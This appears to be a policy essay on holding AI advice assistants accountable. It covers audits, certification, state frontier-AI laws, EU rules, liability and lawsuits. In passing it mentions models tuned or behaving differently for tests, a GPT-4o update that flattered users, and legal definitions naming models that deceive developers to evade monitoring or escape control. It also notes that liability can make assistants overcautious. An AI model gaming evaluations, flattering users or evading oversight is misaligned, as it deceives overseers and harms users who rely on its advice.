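The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
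- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

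The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is strong evidence that incentives change what auditors report. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Pollution is also easier to audit than advice, since a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later.

Credit ratings are closer to advice, because a bad rating may do no visible harm until a borrower defaults years later. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one rating agency's work on collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies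 it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

An auditor of AI developers could easily face the same pressure. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, so losing one client could cost an auditor much of its income.

### When the tested assistant isn't the one people use

Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls properly that day and save money the rest of the year. An AI developer could similarly prepare for an audit by submitting a specially tuned version of its model, as Meta did on Arena, or by training on cases that resemble the test.

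An assistant can behave differently in real use than in testing, even if the developer is honest. A test case might describe a man of sixty with unexplained low iron and ask what he should do, while a real user might mention his tiredness once, halfway through a long conversation about work. The assistant may also remember earlier chats or follow extra instructions from a company that has built it into an app.

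Certificates can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. An annual audit could have examined the company's records of the episode, but would have come too late to warn anyone.

Certifiers could copy the engineers' unannounced visits by opening ordinary accounts and working the set cases into realistic conversations. A large gap between announced and unannounced results would suggest the official test was no longer a good guide. But new accounts lack the months of history that real users build up, so certifiers would also need a sample of real conversations, shared with users' consent.

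### Certificates that few users understand

Even an accurate certificate does little if people ignore it when they choose an assistant. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model two competing companies that can each offer a basic assistant or a more reliable one. The reliable one costs more to develop and run, and it answers more slowly. Its maker can buy truthful certification, but only a share $\lambda$ of users understand it. On average, users perceive the advantage of the reliable assistant as

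$$\Delta=\lambda v-\ell$$

where $v$ is the true value of the extra reliability and $\ell$ is the nuisance of slower answers.

Suppose $v$ is 10, $\ell$ is 2, and the reliable assistant costs 1 more per user to run than the basic one. The reliable assistant is then actually worth 7 more per user. But if only 10% of users understand the certificate, $\Delta$ is −1, so the reliable assistant seems worse than the basic one.

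The model's formulas also include how strongly users prefer a familiar provider. With that preference set at 3, the company with the reliable assistant wins 39% of the market and earns about 0.9, before paying for development and certification. It would earn 1.5 by offering the basic assistant, like its rival. If half of users understood the certificate, the company would win 61% of the market with the reliable assistant and earn about 2.2, which might be enough to justify the investment.

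Zhang and colleagues call the first situation a quality trap if society would be better off with one reliable provider, even after paying to develop it. Clearer certificates can help companies escape it. A minimum standard works without users' understanding, but it also takes the fast, cheap assistant away from people who only want help with a recipe. Liability makes unreliable assistants more expensive for the companies that sell them. The model is purely theoretical and assumes that certificates are always truthful, but those in Gujarat often weren't.

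### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
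| Must large developers publish a safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must large developers have an independent audit? | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted its own law in July and became the first state to require independent audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from asking companies to document their precautions to asking them to show that the precautions work. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires outside audits of large online platforms.

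Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the one it wrote for itself. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and could hire a different one the next year. The audit rules don't include the measures that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, which were randomly assigning auditors, paying them from a central fund and making unannounced second checks.

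Slow harm from ordinary advice is almost certainly outside the scope of these audits. The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which all three laws define in nearly the same words. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
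- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

If an assistant advised 100,000 men with unexplained low iron and reassured them as often as the trained assistant in the earlier example, nearly 4,800 would learn late that they were seriously ill. This wouldn't count as a catastrophe under any of the three laws, because each late diagnosis is a separate incident and bad medical advice isn't on the list. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which is true of much health and money advice.

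Members of the public can report "critical safety incidents", but this term covers events such as a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The man with low iron would have nothing to report under these rules. He also couldn't sue under them, because only state attorneys general can enforce the three laws, according to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. He could still bring an ordinary claim, such as one for negligence.

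The Illinois audits might indirectly help with ordinary advice by creating a profession of auditors who know how to examine AI companies. That profession barely exists yet, and it has until 2028 to develop.

### Monitoring in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering ordinary advice. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Many AI medical devices are high-risk, as are some tools that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about tiredness. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

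Separately, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents. The Act's definition includes serious harm to one person's health, even if an AI system caused it only indirectly. A single late cancer diagnosis could therefore qualify, which is a much lower threshold than 50 injured people, though a broken friendship wouldn't. But the company can report the diagnosis only if it learns of it and connects it with the conversation.

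### Liability for harm that is hard to prove

Liability was the most effective safeguard in the student markets, but nobody there had to prove a claim.

In principle, liability could add exactly what ratings leave out. To the man with low iron, reassurance seemed worth 0.8 and a referral 0.5, but reassurance also carried an expected later loss of 1. Suppose that approval is worth as much to the developer as these visible benefits are to the user, and that a share $s$ of harmed users win full compensation. The two answers are then worth the following to the developer:

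$$\text{reassurance: }0.8-s\qquad\text{referral: }0.5$$

If every harmed user won compensation, reassurance would be worth −0.2 to the developer, the same as its true value to the user. The developer prefers the referral if more than 30% of harmed users win it. If only 2% do, reassurance is worth 0.78 to the developer and remains more profitable.

A success rate as low as 2% is plausible for delayed harms. The man would have to show that a better answer would have sent him to a doctor, that the doctor would have found the tumour, and that finding it nine months earlier would have changed the outcome. Suppose these steps have probabilities of 80%, 90% and 60%, each assuming that the previous step happened. Each is more likely than not, but together they give

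$$0.8\times0.9\times0.6\approx0.43$$

A court that required a probability above 50% would reject his claim. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, which would help him only if he had connected the illness with the conversation.

A regulator could avoid this problem by using outcome data to charge the developer for the additional late diagnoses across a whole group, without having to identify which patients were affected.

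Liability can also make an assistant too cautious, since the assistant's maker doesn't pay for needless referrals. Ratings partly protect against this because people dislike advice that wastes their time, but ratings don't help when users neither notice the overtreatment nor pay for it.

### Should the developer or the user pay?

Many people receive AI advice through a professional, such as a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion. Liability rules then determine whether the professional or the developer should pay for a mistake. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this choice in a theoretical model. The professional chooses between a safe option and a risky one, can ask an AI which is better, and can then check its answer at some cost. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but the professional can't see how much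 it has spent.

Suppose an operation is worth 1 to the doctor but has a 30% risk of causing the patient harm of 20 on the same scale. An AI that is right 90% of the time recommends the operation. By Bayes' rule, the risk falls to about 4.5% and the expected harm to 0.9, slightly less than the benefit. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, the risk is still about 16% and the expected harm is 3.1. A doctor who must pay for that harm will check the answer or refuse to operate. If the developer pays, the doctor may go ahead unless they worry about the patient or their own reputation.

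Liability encourages a professional to check the AI's output and a developer to build a more accurate AI. De Chiara and colleagues found that the professional should be liable only when this leads to checking that is needed. Once the AI is accurate enough to use without checks, making the developer liable works better.

Some of their other results are less intuitive. A better AI can make matters worse for a time, because professionals stop checking it before it is reliable enough. When professionals get better at catching errors, the developer can have less incentive to prevent them. Developer liability can even reduce the use of AI, because professionals may foresee that they won't bother to check its answers and avoid it to protect their reputations.

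The model is about experts whose decisions harm other people. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own health bears the harm from a bad answer themselves, so they have a strong reason to check it but often lack the knowledge to do so. If the model's reasoning carries over to such users, it supports making the developer liable, because users who bear the loss still do little useful checking.

The law on liability for AI advice is unsettled. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. De Chiara and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether this protection covers chatbots, which learn from other people's text but write their own answers.

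The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and doesn't require an injured person to prove the maker was negligent. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still show the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can sometimes presume this. The directive doesn't cover a purely financial loss, like that of the woman who cashed in her pension. The EU withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some other claims easier.

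Developers can also accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who face copyright claims over what its AI produces. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing the problem. A developer could also promise to pay a user's penalty if its assistant makes a mistake about tax rules, where the error and the loss are both easy to document.

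### The cases now in court

Several lawsuits will test whether developers are liable for what their chatbots tell people. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim much like the earlier example of the woman with a blood clot. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says this led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

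In another case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce her seizure medicine. She later died. The parents argue that the chatbot was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The number of cases is growing quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints by eight state attorneys general and five complaints by private plaintiffs, all from the same period in October 2026. Many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old and others over harm to users' mental health.

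So far these are only allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the maker of a general-purpose assistant is liable for harmful personal advice. The cases are also a poor guide to which harms are most common. A sudden embolism or a death leads a family to look through the chat history. Someone whose pension grew slightly too slowly for 20 years has no reason to look, and a lawyer would be unlikely to take the case.

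### Licences and duties of care

Patients don't usually have to judge for themselves whether a doctor is competent. A licensing body requires training and examinations before a doctor may practise, and can withdraw the licence later. Doctors also have a duty of care, which means they must treat patients as a reasonably competent doctor would. Some financial advisers have a further duty to put their clients' interests before their own.

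A licence would suit an AI assistant less well than a doctor. A doctor who passes an exam will probably know much the same next month, but a developer can replace a model overnight. A user may also ask about a rash, a rental contract and a pension in one conversation, and these fall under three different professions. Licensing also doesn't guarantee honest or careful advice, since the Swiss dentists who recommended unnecessary treatment were qualified.

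A duty of care is easier to adapt, because a court can ask whether an answer was reasonable given what the user had said. An assistant that failed to send the man with low iron for further tests would fall short, even if it was friendly and everything it said was true. But the developer would owe nothing if the assistant reassured a user about a symptom that is almost always harmless and the user turned out to be the rare exception. Developers would therefore have less reason to refer everyone than if they had to pay for every missed illness.

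A duty of care works only if developers can predict what courts will consider reasonable. A court might compare the assistant with a family doctor, a specialist or a well-read friend, and each comparison could require a different answer. A developer that doesn't know which standard applies may choose the most cautious answer. The user must also still prove that the careless answer caused the harm.

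### What users could lose

All these remedies cost money, and much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. A $2 million audit takes 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), expresses a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. Exempting them protects competition, but a small company can also build a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

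The greater loss could be cheap advice itself. In the test of medical cases by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing was riskier than following any of the AI systems. Suppose the risk of severe harm is 10% with an assistant, 5% with a doctor and, as in that test, 37% with no help. If a new rule stopped assistants from answering medical questions, and a share $x$ of users saw a doctor instead while the rest did nothing, the average risk would be

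$$0.05x+0.37(1-x)$$

This is below 10% only if $x$ exceeds about 84%. Where doctors are expensive or far away, such a rule could easily do more harm than good. People might also switch to assistants from companies the rule doesn't cover.

The same argument applies to financial advice, since Choukhmane and colleagues found that an assistant's everyday advice about money was mostly sensible. Few people with less than $10,000 in savings could afford a human adviser. If a developer stopped its assistant from answering money questions for fear of lawsuits, many of these people would have nobody to ask.

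Regulators could reduce these losses by limiting strict rules to subjects where mistakes are dangerous and experts largely agree on the right answer, such as drug doses and emergency symptoms. A certifier could test assistants on those subjects often and without warning, while assistants remained free to help with budgets, letters and recipes. For advice on a family quarrel, a certifier could at most check whether the assistant asks for the other person's side.
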